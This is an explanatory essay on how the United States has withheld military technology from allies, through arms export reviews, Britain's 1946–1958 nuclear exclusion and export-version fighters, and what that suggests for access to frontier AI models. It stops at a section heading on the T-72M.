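# Will advanced AI be withheld from other nations, as military technology has been?

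## How technology is held back from allies, and how a lag is measured

Export controls are laws that limit who outside a country may receive a technology. Countries that lead in a military technology have applied them to allies as well as enemies, and an ally may get the technology late, in a weaker version, or not at all. Whether the strongest artificial intelligence will spread the same way became a practical question in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to keep two of its models from foreign nationals everywhere, including citizens of allied countries. The order lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In early August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for developers of the most capable models but declined to publish it, according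 to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Allied governments therefore have no published rule for when they will get the next American model.

A supplier can withhold technology from an ally in four ways. It can refuse to provide it, as when the US Congress barred exports of the F-22 fighter. It can provide the same technology that its own forces use, but later. It can sell an *export version*, which it has deliberately made less capable for foreign buyers. Or it can let the ally use the full technology but keep the means to switch it off.

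Real cases mix these. An export version often arrives late as well. If a later government reverses a refusal, the refusal turns out to have been a delay, and nobody can know that in advance. Revocable access is hard to impose on weapons, because a tank in a foreign depot runs without its maker's permission, but American export conditions come close. William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, described them to the Senate in *Retooling U.S Arms Cooperation for a More Dangerous World* (2025). He lists limits on how, when and why a buyer may use American equipment, and on who may maintain it. An ally that depends on American parts and technicians has only limited control over its aircraft.

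### Measuring the lag

The *export lag* is the time between a technology entering service in the country that made it and its reaching a foreign user. "Reaching" can mean the day a foreign government signs a contract, the day of the first delivery abroad, or the day the first foreign unit is ready to fight with it. For example, a hypothetical torpedo enters service with the US Navy in January 2010. An ally signs for it in January 2016, receives the first one in July 2019, and declares its first submarine crew operational with it in January 2022. The lag can correctly be given as six years to the contract, nine and a half years to the first delivery, or twelve years to operational readiness.

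The contract date is closest to the political decision, so it is the best guide to how long the supplier was unwilling to share. Measuring to first delivery adds the wait for production, and measuring to the operational date also adds delays from the ally's own budget and training, for which the supplier is hardly responsible. People will be tempted to choose the twelve-year figure to show that allies fare badly, or the six-year figure to defend the system. First delivery is probably the least bad choice for comparing things as different as a torpedo and an AI model, since it is when the ally first has anything at all.

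If the torpedo of 2019 was an export version with a poorer homing system, the lag for the full version was still running in 2019 and may never end, which a table entry of "nine and a half years" would hide. Withholding also doesn't account for the whole lag, because home forces wait for factories too. If the US Navy waited three years between ordering its own torpedoes and getting them, then most of the time between the ally's contract and its first delivery was ordinary manufacturing, and the six years before the contract are the part that needs a political explanation.

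### How the United States releases a weapon

The main US law is the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The State Department applies it through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the weapons, software and technical data on the US Munitions List. An ally can buy from the US government, in a foreign military sale, or directly from an American company, which then needs a licence (Aldisert and Cook, 2025, *Improving Arms Sales, Technology Transfer, and Defense Industrial Cooperation*). The Pentagon runs the government sales and reviews every transfer for security, but only the State and Commerce Departments can authorise one, according to the Pentagon's own training school for arms sales (DSCU, 2024).

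A government sale begins with a letter of request, often after the ally has consulted American officials about what it needs. For classified or advanced systems, US military staff in the ally's country can start the security review before the letter by sending in an assessment that answers a fixed list of questions. *Technology Transfer and Disclosure*, a chapter of the manual of the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the Pentagon office that administers the sales, lists them. They include whether the system would be the first of its kind in the region, how neighbours would react, whether the ally can keep it safe, and whether the ally could get something comparable from another supplier. Officials presumably ask about the last point, called *foreign availability*, because a refusal protects little when the buyer can go elsewhere. Officials must also avoid raising the ally's hopes, so they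 need clearance to share even an unclassified price estimate if a proposal would eventually disclose classified information.

The *release review* decides which foreign countries may receive a system or its technical information. The National Disclosure Policy sets the rules for classified military information. Officials may share such information only if the United States gets a clearly defined benefit, the office that produced the information consents, and an agreement binds the ally to protect it. Only a committee, the head of the Pentagon, or the Pentagon's deputy head can grant exceptions.

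Classification is one of many hurdles. McGinn and Roche (2023), in *A “Build Allied” Approach to Increase Industrial Base Capacity*, count 13 separate review processes, which officials call "pipes", for stealth, electronic warfare and other sensitive technologies. A system with leading-edge capabilities has to pass through ten or more. A company that applies to the State Department for a licence too early will typically get its application back without a decision. In the review for secure radios and data links, most countries outside NATO normally qualify only if an American command needs the link, according to DSCA; an ally's own wish to link up with American forces is not enough.

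The State Department assesses the sale under the president's arms transfer policy, including the sale's effect on regional stability, according to a 2026 DSCA memorandum. Presidents rewrite that policy, and a February 2026 executive order, the White House's *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy*, makes arms transfers an intentional "tool of American foreign policy" and a means of expanding American industry. Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* argues that the order puts commercial aims above strategic ones. If so, an ally's ability to pay now counts for more, relative to its military case, than it did before.

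Next, the State Department informally tells the two foreign affairs committees of a large sale 20 to 40 days before formally notifying Congress. If a member objects during this period, the department generally holds back the formal notice. That notice starts a wait of 30 days, or 15 for NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand. Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) puts the notice threshold for major equipment at $14 million, or $25 million for that group of close allies. Congress can stop a sale by joint resolution but never has. In 2019 both houses passed three resolutions against parts of a package for Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed all three. An administration can also skip the wait by declaring an emergency, as Secretaries of State did for Ukraine in 2022 and for Israel in 2023. Congress mostly influences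 sales during the informal stage, when objections have changed the timing and contents of some sales.

After the notice period, the US government can issue its letter of offer, and the sale takes effect when the ally signs and pays a deposit. A timetable from DSCU allows 45 to 150 days for the offer stage but sets no limit for the earlier stages. The Pentagon then has to place its own contract with the manufacturer, which takes 18 months on average, according to a figure cited by McGinn and Roche. Manufacture, transport and training follow, and Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2025) describes this phase as typically the longest. If industry must first expand production, Greenwalt adds 18 to 24 months. So the congressional waits, which get much of the public attention, delay a close ally by some weeks, while release review, contracting and manufacturing together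 take years.

People disagree about how much of this delay is intended. According to Greenwalt, when the system took shape in the 1970s, American policy aimed to delay the spread of disruptive weapons for as long as possible, which the United States could do because it dominated military research. He also told the senators that the process is no different for Zambia or Ecuador than for a NATO country. That is slightly overstated, since close allies have the shorter notice period and the higher thresholds, and NATO members have their own rules for secure communications. But these concessions save only days or weeks and don't shorten the slow stages.

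Greenwalt was arguing for a faster process for close allies, so his account is not impartial, but a survey of allies is consistent with it. Aldisert and Cook surveyed countries that have reciprocal defence procurement agreements with the United States, plus South Korea. The thirteen that replied named release review and ITAR as particularly hard to deal with, and acknowledged that their own national procedures added friction too.

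DTSA's *Technology Release Policies*, from the Pentagon's technology security office, describes policies, set before any request arrives, that provide a baseline review for a given technology and a group of possible recipients so that later requests move faster. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress requires the Pentagon to set up a framework for better release procedures, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Conference Text Legislative Summary*. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary* lists a provision under which the AUKUS partners (Australia, Britain and the United States) would no longer need licences to transfer covered items among themselves.

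### Weapons that nobody designed for export

A weapon in foreign hands may reach a third country, or the buyer's own engineers may take it apart. *Anti-tamper* measures are hardware and software features that make it hard to extract secrets from a system someone already possesses. They protect what the Pentagon calls critical program information, such as an algorithm or component whose exposure would take away American forces' advantage. Under DSCA's manual, officials may not offer a system containing such information abroad until the Pentagon's anti-tamper office has approved a protection plan in writing. If no plan exists, the programme must submit one at least 60 days before the planned offer. Testing of the protection must end 60 days before any hardware leaves the country.

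Engineering is the expensive part of preparing a system for export. A programme normally settles its anti-tamper plan before the critical design review, after which changes become costly. If an ally asks for a system designed only for American forces, engineers have to reopen the finished design, remove or replace whatever the ally may not have, protect the rest and test it all again. McGinn and Roche report that export versions made "after the fact" cost much more than designing for export from the start. Allied firms can seldom help early on, because the documents that set out what a new weapon must do regularly carry a marking that bars all foreigners from reading them.

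Congress authorised a pilot programme in the defence act for fiscal 2011 to build exportability into early designs, and in 2018 the Trump administration made exportability a requirement for new systems. But the president's budget for fiscal 2023 included only $12.6 million in base funding for the pilot's successor, which is very little by Pentagon standards. Programme managers also have little incentive to plan for exports, because their performance reviews do not always cover foreign sales. Allies can therefore wait years for a system that nobody decided to withhold. The redesign that removes a capability from the export version is often also what delays it.

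### Dual-use goods, deemed exports and letters to single companies

Most advanced technology is not a weapon. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security regulates *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses, under a separate set of rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Items on the Munitions List need approval before export, but dual-use goods need a licence only if a rule requires one, and much trade in them with allies needs none.

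Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the purpose. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives the example of a single piece of technical information. Sending it to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, giving it to a South African in the United States may need one, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be forbidden. Information that is already public generally falls outside the regulations. The bureau can also relax controls on individual items when comparable goods are available from foreign sources, which are also a factor in the review of weapons.

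The South African's case is a *deemed export*, a release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. If a British engineer reads controlled source code in a California laboratory, for example, that counts as an export to Britain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the person's country is that of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A control on a technology can therefore shut allies' citizens out of the American teams building it.

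Commerce usually imposes a control by publishing a rule. It can also send a single company an *is-informed letter*, which imposes a licence requirement on specified transactions immediately and without public rulemaking. The June 2026 order to Anthropic took this form. The letter works much faster than anything in the arms sales system. It can also cut off technology that an ally's citizens are already using, whereas release review delays technology the ally has never had.

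### Frontier models and the ways to reach them

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it with a long computation that adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the *model weights*, until the program writes, reasons and codes well. The weights and the program's basic design together make up the complete working model. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own computers, remove its safeguards or study it to build a rival. Weights are therefore the closest thing in AI to a delivered weapon, although a copy costs almost nothing to make and the developer keeps the original.

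Most users of frontier models never receive the weights. They have *hosted access*, meaning the model stays on the provider's servers and users send it questions over the internet. The provider can change the model, limit it for some users or cut them off. Whether such access counts as an export is unsettled. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that a bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now.

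A model's answers may also be controlled information if they are useful enough. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers plain questions about several categories of weapons, and Just Security published the results. In at least one category, every model gave information that would probably count as technical data under ITAR. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, so this is only a proof of concept. Hosted access also leaks more slowly through *distillation*, in which a rival collects a great many answers from a model and trains its own model on them.

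An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer can't revoke a downloaded copy, so an ally that has one can keep using it whatever Washington later decides. Open-weight models therefore strongly affect foreign availability, since a country cut off from an American hosted model can use the best one it can download instead.

The four forms of withholding work differently when the technology is a hosted model. A provider can refuse accounts to a whole country. It can open the model first to *trusted partners*, organisations approved to use it before or instead of the general public, and make everyone else wait. It can give certain customers a weaker version by changing settings or tightening safeguards, without a new factory line. Because customers use the model through the provider's service, the provider can also revoke their access, which is hard to arrange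 with a tank.

The export lag changes too. Its three end points nearly coincide, because a foreign customer can sign up, get access and start work on the same day. The starting point becomes harder to fix, because developers use new models internally before release. Just Security notes that these internal models may be more capable than the public ones. A model might be used for two months inside its developer, then for one month by trusted American partners, and then be released worldwide on a single day. The foreign lag is zero if counted from general release, one month if counted from the first use by an outside American organisation, and three months if counted from the first internal use.

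## Nuclear weapons and Britain's exclusion from 1946 to 1958

Britain began the first national project to build an atomic bomb and merged it with the American one in 1943. In 1946 an American law cut Britain off from information on making nuclear weapons, and the exclusion lasted until 1958. Few allies have had a stronger claim to a technology than Britain, which had helped create the bomb and held signed promises of cooperation.

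### The wartime agreements

In July 1941 a committee of British scientists set out how to make a bomb from uranium, and by September Churchill's government had become the first to decide to acquire one. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the British thought they were ahead in the science and showed no enthusiasm when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell had argued against leaving the work to the Americans, because whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could "dictate terms to the rest of the world". A year later Britain had neither the steel nor the skilled workers for even a pilot plant. The American effort, the Manhattan Project, had grown enormously, and the Americans now saw little reason to let British scientists in.

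Roosevelt and Churchill ended the standoff in August 1943 with the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Each country promised not to use the bomb against third parties, or give them information about it, without the other's consent. Scientists working on the same part of the project would exchange information fully, but the two countries would share information on designing, building and running the large plants only under special arrangements, where these helped to finish the bomb sooner. The agreement gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb but no clear peacetime right to information on how to make one.

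In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that full nuclear collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat until both sides ended it. Brown writes that Roosevelt never told any member of his government about the agreement. Roosevelt died the following April, and when the British brought the agreement up, American officials did not know what they meant.

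In November 1945 President Truman himself signed a declaration with the prime ministers of Britain and Canada that they desired "full and effective cooperation". When Britain's Clement Attlee then asked for help with reactors to make plutonium, the other material for a bomb, Truman answered that the phrase covered only basic scientific information. According to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a history that the State Department official Arneson wrote for colleagues, the Americans also questioned helping to build such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. By Truman's own account, in Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons*, the joint committee on these questions reached a complete deadlock on 15 April 1946. The administration was therefore refusing to share the most useful information before Congress made sharing it illegal.

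### The McMahon Act

In August 1946, Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act*, usually called the McMahon Act after Senator Brien McMahon. It moved the American programme from the army to a civilian commission and created a category called *restricted data*, which covered the making and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs) and the use of that material for power. Anyone who passed on such data to give an advantage to "any foreign nation" faced up to twenty years in prison, or possibly death if the purpose was to injure the United States. The Act made no exception for Britain. It also barred the commission from supplying fissionable material to any foreign government.

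A treaty later approved by the Senate, or an international agreement later approved by Congress, would override the Act. The wartime agreements did not qualify because Roosevelt had made them without Congress and before the Act existed. Only Congress could readmit Britain, which is probably a large part of why the exclusion lasted so long.

McMahon's original bill had offered some prospect of scientific exchange with other countries. In February 1946, while Congress was considering it, news broke of a Soviet spy network in Canada. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in the project's Montreal laboratory. Congress made one section of the bill stricter and changed its title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". Many Americans believed that their country had a secret it could keep. The atomic scientists said publicly that no such secret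 existed, but Brown argues that the publicity around each spy case reinforced the belief.

Churchill preferred another explanation, that Congress had not known about the wartime promises. He showed McMahon the Quebec Agreement at the British embassy in Washington on 8 January 1952, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 14 April 1954* (1954). Hansard's *HC Deb 05 April 1954* (1954) records Churchill quoting the senator's response: "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act." A few weeks after the meeting, McMahon said publicly that nobody had told his committee about the agreements when it wrote the law. Churchill's government planned a history of the wartime collaboration to persuade Congress to relax the Act, according to University of Toronto Libraries' *December 1953-January 1954*.

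Congress did not learn of the Quebec terms until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). But the reaction of leading members makes McMahon's remark hard to accept. Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a meeting he held as secretary of defense in November 1947 with two influential senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper. Both had known for some time about Britain's veto over the bomb. The State Department planned to end the veto, and Vandenberg said he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the department failed. If Congress had been told in 1946, it could easily have been just as angry and given Britain no exemption. McMahon was also talking to a visiting prime minister and had reason to be gracious.

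Attlee told the Commons in 1954 that the American administration had been fully prepared to keep its promises until the Senate stopped it. His account is hard to reconcile with Truman's replies to him in 1946.

### What still got through

Some information did reach Britain, mainly when the United States wanted something in return. Under a July 1946 arrangement the two countries split new uranium ore equally, so stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 Britain gave up its veto and let the United States take most of the ore. In return it received information in nine agreed areas, though Arneson acknowledged that the Americans were more restrictive in practice than Britain would have liked. After the first Soviet test in 1949 the British pressed for complete collaboration. Any chance of that ended in February 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist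 in the British programme, was exposed for giving the Soviet Union bomb information he had acquired at Los Alamos during the war.

In October 1951 Congress amended the Act through *Public Law 235* (1951). The commission could now share data on reactors and the production of fissionable material with a country whose security it judged adequate, but not data on the design or fabrication of weapons. Automatic Ballpoint's blog essay *Underground Testing* (2010) argues that cooperation continued "underground" for the whole twelve years. This seems fair for uranium supply and some of the science, but it is not true of weapon design, which Britain had to work out for itself.

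### Britain's own bombs

A small group of ministers secretly decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb, with the main economic ministers absent. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told them that Britain could not afford to "acquiesce in an American monopoly". Britain tested its first device in October 1952, just over seven years after the first American explosion. A month later the United States exploded a thermonuclear device, which uses the fusion of light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as earlier bombs. Churchill, the prime minister, told the Commons that the first authoritative disclosure of the results was a congressman's speech in Chicago in February 1954. He was "astonished" at some of the facts in the speech, although Britain had by then been a nuclear power for more than a year.

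Churchill's government decided in July 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb. Accounts differ on whether Britain's 1957 tests achieved one. *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, concluded that none of that year's four tests was a hydrogen bomb test in the modern sense, and that they had as much to do with impressing Washington as with building the weapon. It warned that its account might contain errors because of official secrecy. Later histories treat the November 1957 test as a successful hydrogen bomb test. Either way, American officials had reason to think that Britain had the weapon or soon would.

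Under a project that began in 1957, the United States provided American bombs for the Royal Air Force until Britain had enough of its own. American personnel kept custody of the bombs, so the United States could withdraw them. Britain thus had access to complete weapons before it had full access to their designs.

### Why the United States relented

The United States and Britain signed a Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and it took effect on 4 August, according to the UK Government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958). Britain had waited thirteen years from the first American use of the bomb, in August 1945, for shared weapon information. It had waited about four years for information on thermonuclear weapons, which entered the American stockpile in 1954.

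Many accounts credit the end of Britain's exclusion to its demonstrated ability to build atomic weapons. The best evidence is the 1958 amendment to the law, in which Congress allowed help with weapon design only for an ally that had already made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons. Britain was the only ally that met this condition. Withholding designs from a country that can make its own protects little, and the same reasoning underlies foreign availability in arms sales. But Britain tested a bomb in 1952 and got little American help over the next five years, so ability alone can't have been enough.

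Relations had begun to improve before the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower had long thought the Act unreasonable towards allies, and in the summer of 1956 the US Air Force decided to share some of its targeting plans with Britain. The Suez crisis interrupted those talks, but they resumed early in 1957. The timing suggests that Sputnik then helped to end Britain's exclusion. The launch was a sign that Soviet missiles were ahead, and American leaders suddenly felt vulnerable. Harold Macmillan, the new prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower proposing that they pool their efforts, and the two soon met in Washington and agreed to start afresh on nuclear collaboration. I would guess that Sputnik mattered most in Congress.

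The official reason was alliance politics. Eisenhower (1958), in *Memorandum Concerning Proposed Agreement With the United Kingdom*, noted that Britain was making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence. Britain had hosted American bombers since 1948, and both governments wanted to repair the damage from Suez. But the memorandum is weak evidence of motive, because the law required the president to confirm that Britain met this condition. The bases had also been there for ten years without leading to an agreement. On balance, Britain's weapons programme best explains why Congress readmitted Britain rather than another ally, and Sputnik best explains why it did so in 1958.

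The agreement did not entitle Britain to all information. In the later amended text from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the country that owns the information still decides whether sharing it would pose an "unreasonable risk" to its own security.

### Missiles and submarines for some allies

Britain next needed a way to deliver its warheads. The United States offered Skybolt, a missile launched from bombers, and the US Navy got the use of a submarine base at Holy Loch in Scotland, according to The National Interest's *The Pressures of Nuclear War Almost Broke the U.S.-UK Alliance*. Washington cancelled Skybolt in 1962 because it no longer needed the missile, which left Britain without a replacement for its ageing bombers. After an emergency meeting between Macmillan and President Kennedy, the United States agreed to sell Britain Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, for use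 with British warheads.

American submarines first went on patrol with Polaris in November 1960. The United States agreed to sell the missile to Britain in April 1963, about two and a half years later. The first British patrol followed in June 1968, seven and a half years after the first American one, and much of that delay was the time Britain took to build its submarines. Britain agreed to buy the later Trident D5 missile in 1982, eight years before the American navy deployed it.

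France tested its own bomb in 1960, but the United States did not offer it an agreement like Britain's. Kennedy offered Polaris missiles on terms similar to Britain's, but the offer was of little use to a country without suitable warheads or submarines, and President de Gaulle declined. In the early 1970s, over 25 years after the first American bomb, the Nixon administration secretly began to give France limited help. American experts commented on French designs and pointed out mistaken approaches. The political scientist Richard Ullman made the arrangement public in 1989. Klare's *Arms Transfers* describes technical assistance to Britain and France as the only exception to an American practice of not exporting nuclear weapons or their technology.

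Canada had also taken part in the wartime project. Its atomic defence agreement with the United States, as published by the Government of Canada, rules out any transfer of atomic weapons or their non-nuclear parts.

Submarine propulsion was even more exclusive. A nuclear submarine can stay submerged for months, and the first one, USS *Nautilus*, entered American service in 1954. The 1958 agreement let Britain buy a complete submarine reactor for HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service in 1963, nine years after *Nautilus* but only four after the first American submarine with the same type of reactor. In May 1959 the United States agreed to sell France enriched uranium for a land-based prototype of a submarine reactor, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*, but did not share the propulsion technology itself.

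No country besides Britain received American naval nuclear propulsion technology until Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership in September 2021, 67 years after *Nautilus* entered service and 63 after the agreement with Britain. Security and Defence PLuS's *Exchange of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information Agreement* (2022) gives the terms on which the three then began to exchange information. Each country "may" share the information needed to design, build and operate military reactors if it judges the risk to its own security reasonable. Under the 2023 plan, Australia will receive its first American submarine in the early 2030s, more than 75 years after *Nautilus* entered service.

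### What the exclusion cost and gained

Britain paid to repeat work the Americans had already done, while it was still recovering from the war. It also knew too little about American plans for nuclear war to plan its own defence properly, even though bombers on its soil made it a likely target. But the programme left it with engineers, plants and something to bargain with. UK Defence Journal quotes Sir William Leonard Owen, an engineer in the programme, who called the Act "probably one of the best things that happened" because it forced the British to think for themselves.

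The gains for the United States are harder to find. The cases of Fuchs and Maclean, the British diplomat who handled atomic affairs in Washington and defected in 1951, show that Congress had good reason to worry about British security. However, Fuchs had collected his information before the Act, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 anyway. The Americans also lost access to some British research, which Vannevar Bush, a leading scientific adviser, thought important to their interests. They gained directly once cooperation resumed. In 1961 the two countries agreed that Britain would test underground in Nevada and the United States would use Britain's site at Christmas Island in the Pacific, according to *'So sophisticated and so barbarous'*, a conference paper on British testing.

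The Act also did not prevent Britain from becoming a nuclear power. Brown attributes the British programme partly to distrust of the United States, and also to fear of the Soviet Union and a wish to remain a great power. British officials had begun planning for plutonium production in September 1945, almost a year before the Act, so Britain might well have built a bomb even with full American cooperation, though it would have had less need to build one alone.

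## Fighter aircraft, from weaker export versions to the F-22 ban and the F-35

The United States has shared nuclear weapon designs with almost no other country, but it has sold fighter aircraft to dozens. Some buyers received the newest fighter within months of the American forces, while others could get only an older or weaker one. No other country has received the F-22.

The US Navy first deployed the F-14, a fighter for shooting down bombers at long range, in September 1974. Iran received its first F-14 in January 1976 and 79 in all, according to The Space Review. Iran's aircraft lacked some classified electronics but otherwise matched the Navy's. The US Air Force's F-15 reached operational capability in September 1975, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *F-15 marks 40 years of flight* (2012). Israel wanted it urgently because Syria had acquired the MiG-25, a Soviet aircraft that flew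 too high for Israel's fighters to intercept. The first F-15 landed in Israel on 10 December 1976, according to Key.Aero's *Enduring Baz*. Israel did not have to wait for new aircraft to be built because the first few had already served in the US Air Force, as JTA's *First of 25 F-15s Purchased from U.S. Due to Arrive Soon* reported at the time.

Four NATO countries did better still. Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway agreed to build the F-16 jointly with the United States, starting with 348 aircraft for their own air forces (Airman Magazine, *Airframe*). An American combat wing in Utah received its first F-16 on 6 January 1979 (Hill Air Force Base, *The 388th Tactical Fighter Wing*), and Belgium's air force received its first, from a Belgian factory, on 26 January (*Belgian Air Force F-16s*). The US Air Force did not declare the F-16 combat-ready until October 1980 (*F-16 Timeline*).

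The first F-22 squadron was ready in December 2005 (Gertler 2009, *Air Force F-22 Fighter Program*, Congressional Research Service). The US Marine Corps declared its first F-35 squadron ready in July 2015, three years after Britain received its first F-35.

| Fighter | Operational in US forces | First foreign delivery | Export lag | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-14 | September 1974 | January 1976 (Iran) | 16 months | The Space Review for the delivery |
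| F-15 | September 1975 | December 1976 (Israel) | 15 months | Edwards Air Force Base; Key.Aero |
| F-16 | October 1980 | January 1979 (Belgium) | None; 21 months early | *F-16 Timeline*; *Belgian Air Force F-16s* |
| F-22 | December 2005 | Never | Permanent refusal | Gertler |
| F-35 | July 2015 | July 2012 (Britain) | None; three years early | Official announcements |

The negative lags depend on the starting date used. Belgium waited 20 days if the count starts with the first F-16 in an American combat wing. Britain kept its first F-35 in the United States for testing and training. The first F-35 that a foreign air force received on its own soil came from an assembly line in Italy in December 2015, about four months after the Marine Corps' declaration. Because the table covers only the first foreign customer for each aircraft, it understates how long most allies waited.

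### Carter's rule that buyers should wait

In May 1977 President Carter tried to make foreign buyers wait as a general rule. His directive, PD-13, prohibited any commitment to sell a newly developed advanced weapon, or to produce one jointly with another country, until American forces had deployed it. The directive, published in the State Department's *Presidential Directive/NSC–13*, also said that the United States would not be the first supplier to bring a significantly higher combat capability into a region. Carter thought that the spread of conventional weapons endangered stability and that the United States, as the largest exporter, had to show restraint first. His announcement of the policy, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Jimmy Carter Administration*, also justified the deployment rule by saying it would remove the Pentagon's incentive to promote foreign sales of a new weapon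 just to lower its own price per unit.

The directive exempted NATO countries, Japan, Australia and New Zealand "as appropriate" and promised to honour American responsibilities for Israel's security. Carter said publicly that he would not permit weapons developed solely for export, but the classified directive allowed their transfer to the treaty allies. The public ban mattered more to manufacturers, because the likely customers for a cheap export fighter were countries outside that group, such as Taiwan and Jordan.

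Carter made exceptions. In February 1978 he proposed F-15s for Saudi Arabia and F-15s and F-16s for Israel, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Transfers and Trade*. No American combat wing had an F-16 until eleven months later, so the sale to Israel went against the deployment rule less than a year after Carter made it.

### Two fighters built to be second best

The aircraft company Northrop had sold more than 2,600 of its simple F-5 fighters to 32 countries and wanted a successor. In July 1978 the US Air Force expressed interest in a new version, the F-5G, for Taiwan, which wanted about 160. President Carter vetoed the sale in October without explaining why. *A Case Study of the F-20 Tigershark* (Martin and Schmidt, 1987) gives the engine as a likely reason, because the US Navy was using the same one in its new F/A-18.

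Meanwhile, friendly governments kept asking for the F-15 and F-16. A refusal might lead them to buy from France, but each sale handed over sensitive technology and took aircraft that American forces wanted. In January 1980 the Carter administration reversed itself and invited companies to develop an export fighter, the FX. *The Export Fighter Program* (Kelly, 1986), an Air Force colonel's account, lists the requirements. The FX had to fall between the F-5E and front-line American fighters in cost and performance, and it was meant mainly to defend the buyer's airspace. Its range would be short, to limit its use for attack, and the buyer should not be able to upgrade it easily without American approval. The companies had to pay for development themselves, with no guaranteed orders.

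Ben Rich, who ran the secret projects division of the rival company Lockheed, was blunter about the FX. In a memoir quoted in Hush-Kit's *F-20 versus Lavi* (2021), he wrote that arming friends was good business and that "being able to shoot them down if they became our enemies" was good strategy. The requirements Kelly lists don't include this, but any aircraft that met them would have been at a disadvantage against an F-15, and American planners almost certainly knew this.

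General Dynamics, the maker of the F-16, responded by replacing the fighter's modern engine with the J79, an older type already approved for export. The resulting F-16/79 had roughly a quarter less thrust and weighed about 1,500 pounds more. It first flew on 29 October 1980, four days after the US Air Force declared the standard F-16 combat-ready. Northrop already had the F-5G, an almost entirely new aircraft despite its name. Northrop's chief executive had asked for 80 percent of the F-16's capability at half the cost.

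The market for these aircraft depended on Washington refusing to sell the F-16. In July 1981 President Reagan replaced PD-13 with a policy that treated arms transfers as a way to strengthen friends and allies (directive text, Reagan Library, 1981). His government then approved sales of front-line fighters case by case. It offered 40 F-16s to Pakistan, which bordered Soviet-occupied Afghanistan, and soon approved sales to Venezuela and South Korea. Clement Zablocki, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called Pakistan an exception and said that only American forces and NATO should have the F-16, but other governments had already seen that they could ask for it too.

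Venezuela flew the F-16/79 and asked for the F-16 instead. Jordan turned down the F-5G in April 1982, and an official at its Washington embassy said, "We have to look for quality rather than quantity." The US government eventually allowed 42 countries to receive briefings on the FX aircraft, but none placed a firm order.

Apart from performance, buyers were put off because the US Air Force flew neither aircraft. This meant they could not rely on American spares and training for decades to come, and it made them suspect that the Americans thought the aircraft second-rate. Kelly adds that governments judged their standing in Washington by the fighters it would sell them. Once Pakistan had F-16s, Jordan wanted some too, to show that it was just as close a friend. Kelly also suspected General Dynamics of using the F-16/79 mainly to draw customers towards the real F-16, though he admits he had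 no direct evidence.

Northrop improved the radar and engine, and in November 1982 the aircraft became the F-20, a name that no longer suggested an updated F-5. The company then tried to win an American order to reassure foreign buyers, but the Navy chose F-16s in a 1984 competition, and in 1986 the Air Force decided to modify F-16s it already owned. Two of the three F-20s crashed during demonstration flights or practice, though investigators found no fault in the aircraft. Northrop gave up at the end of 1986, after it and its subcontractors had spent about $1.2 billion without selling any F-20s.

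Taiwan wanted the F-5G throughout, so the aircraft's failure to sell is weak evidence that countries will refuse an export version. Taiwan could not get the F-16, and in January 1982 the Reagan administration, which was trying to improve relations with China, refused it the F-5G too. The one serious customer was therefore a country that could not get anything better from the United States. Price also makes the poor sales harder to interpret. By 1985 Northrop was offering the US Air Force the F-20 for $15 million with support, and General Dynamics answered with a stripped-down F-16 for $13.5 million. A foreign buyer who expected similar prices had little reason to accept the lesser aircraft.

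### The T-72M and allies without another supplier

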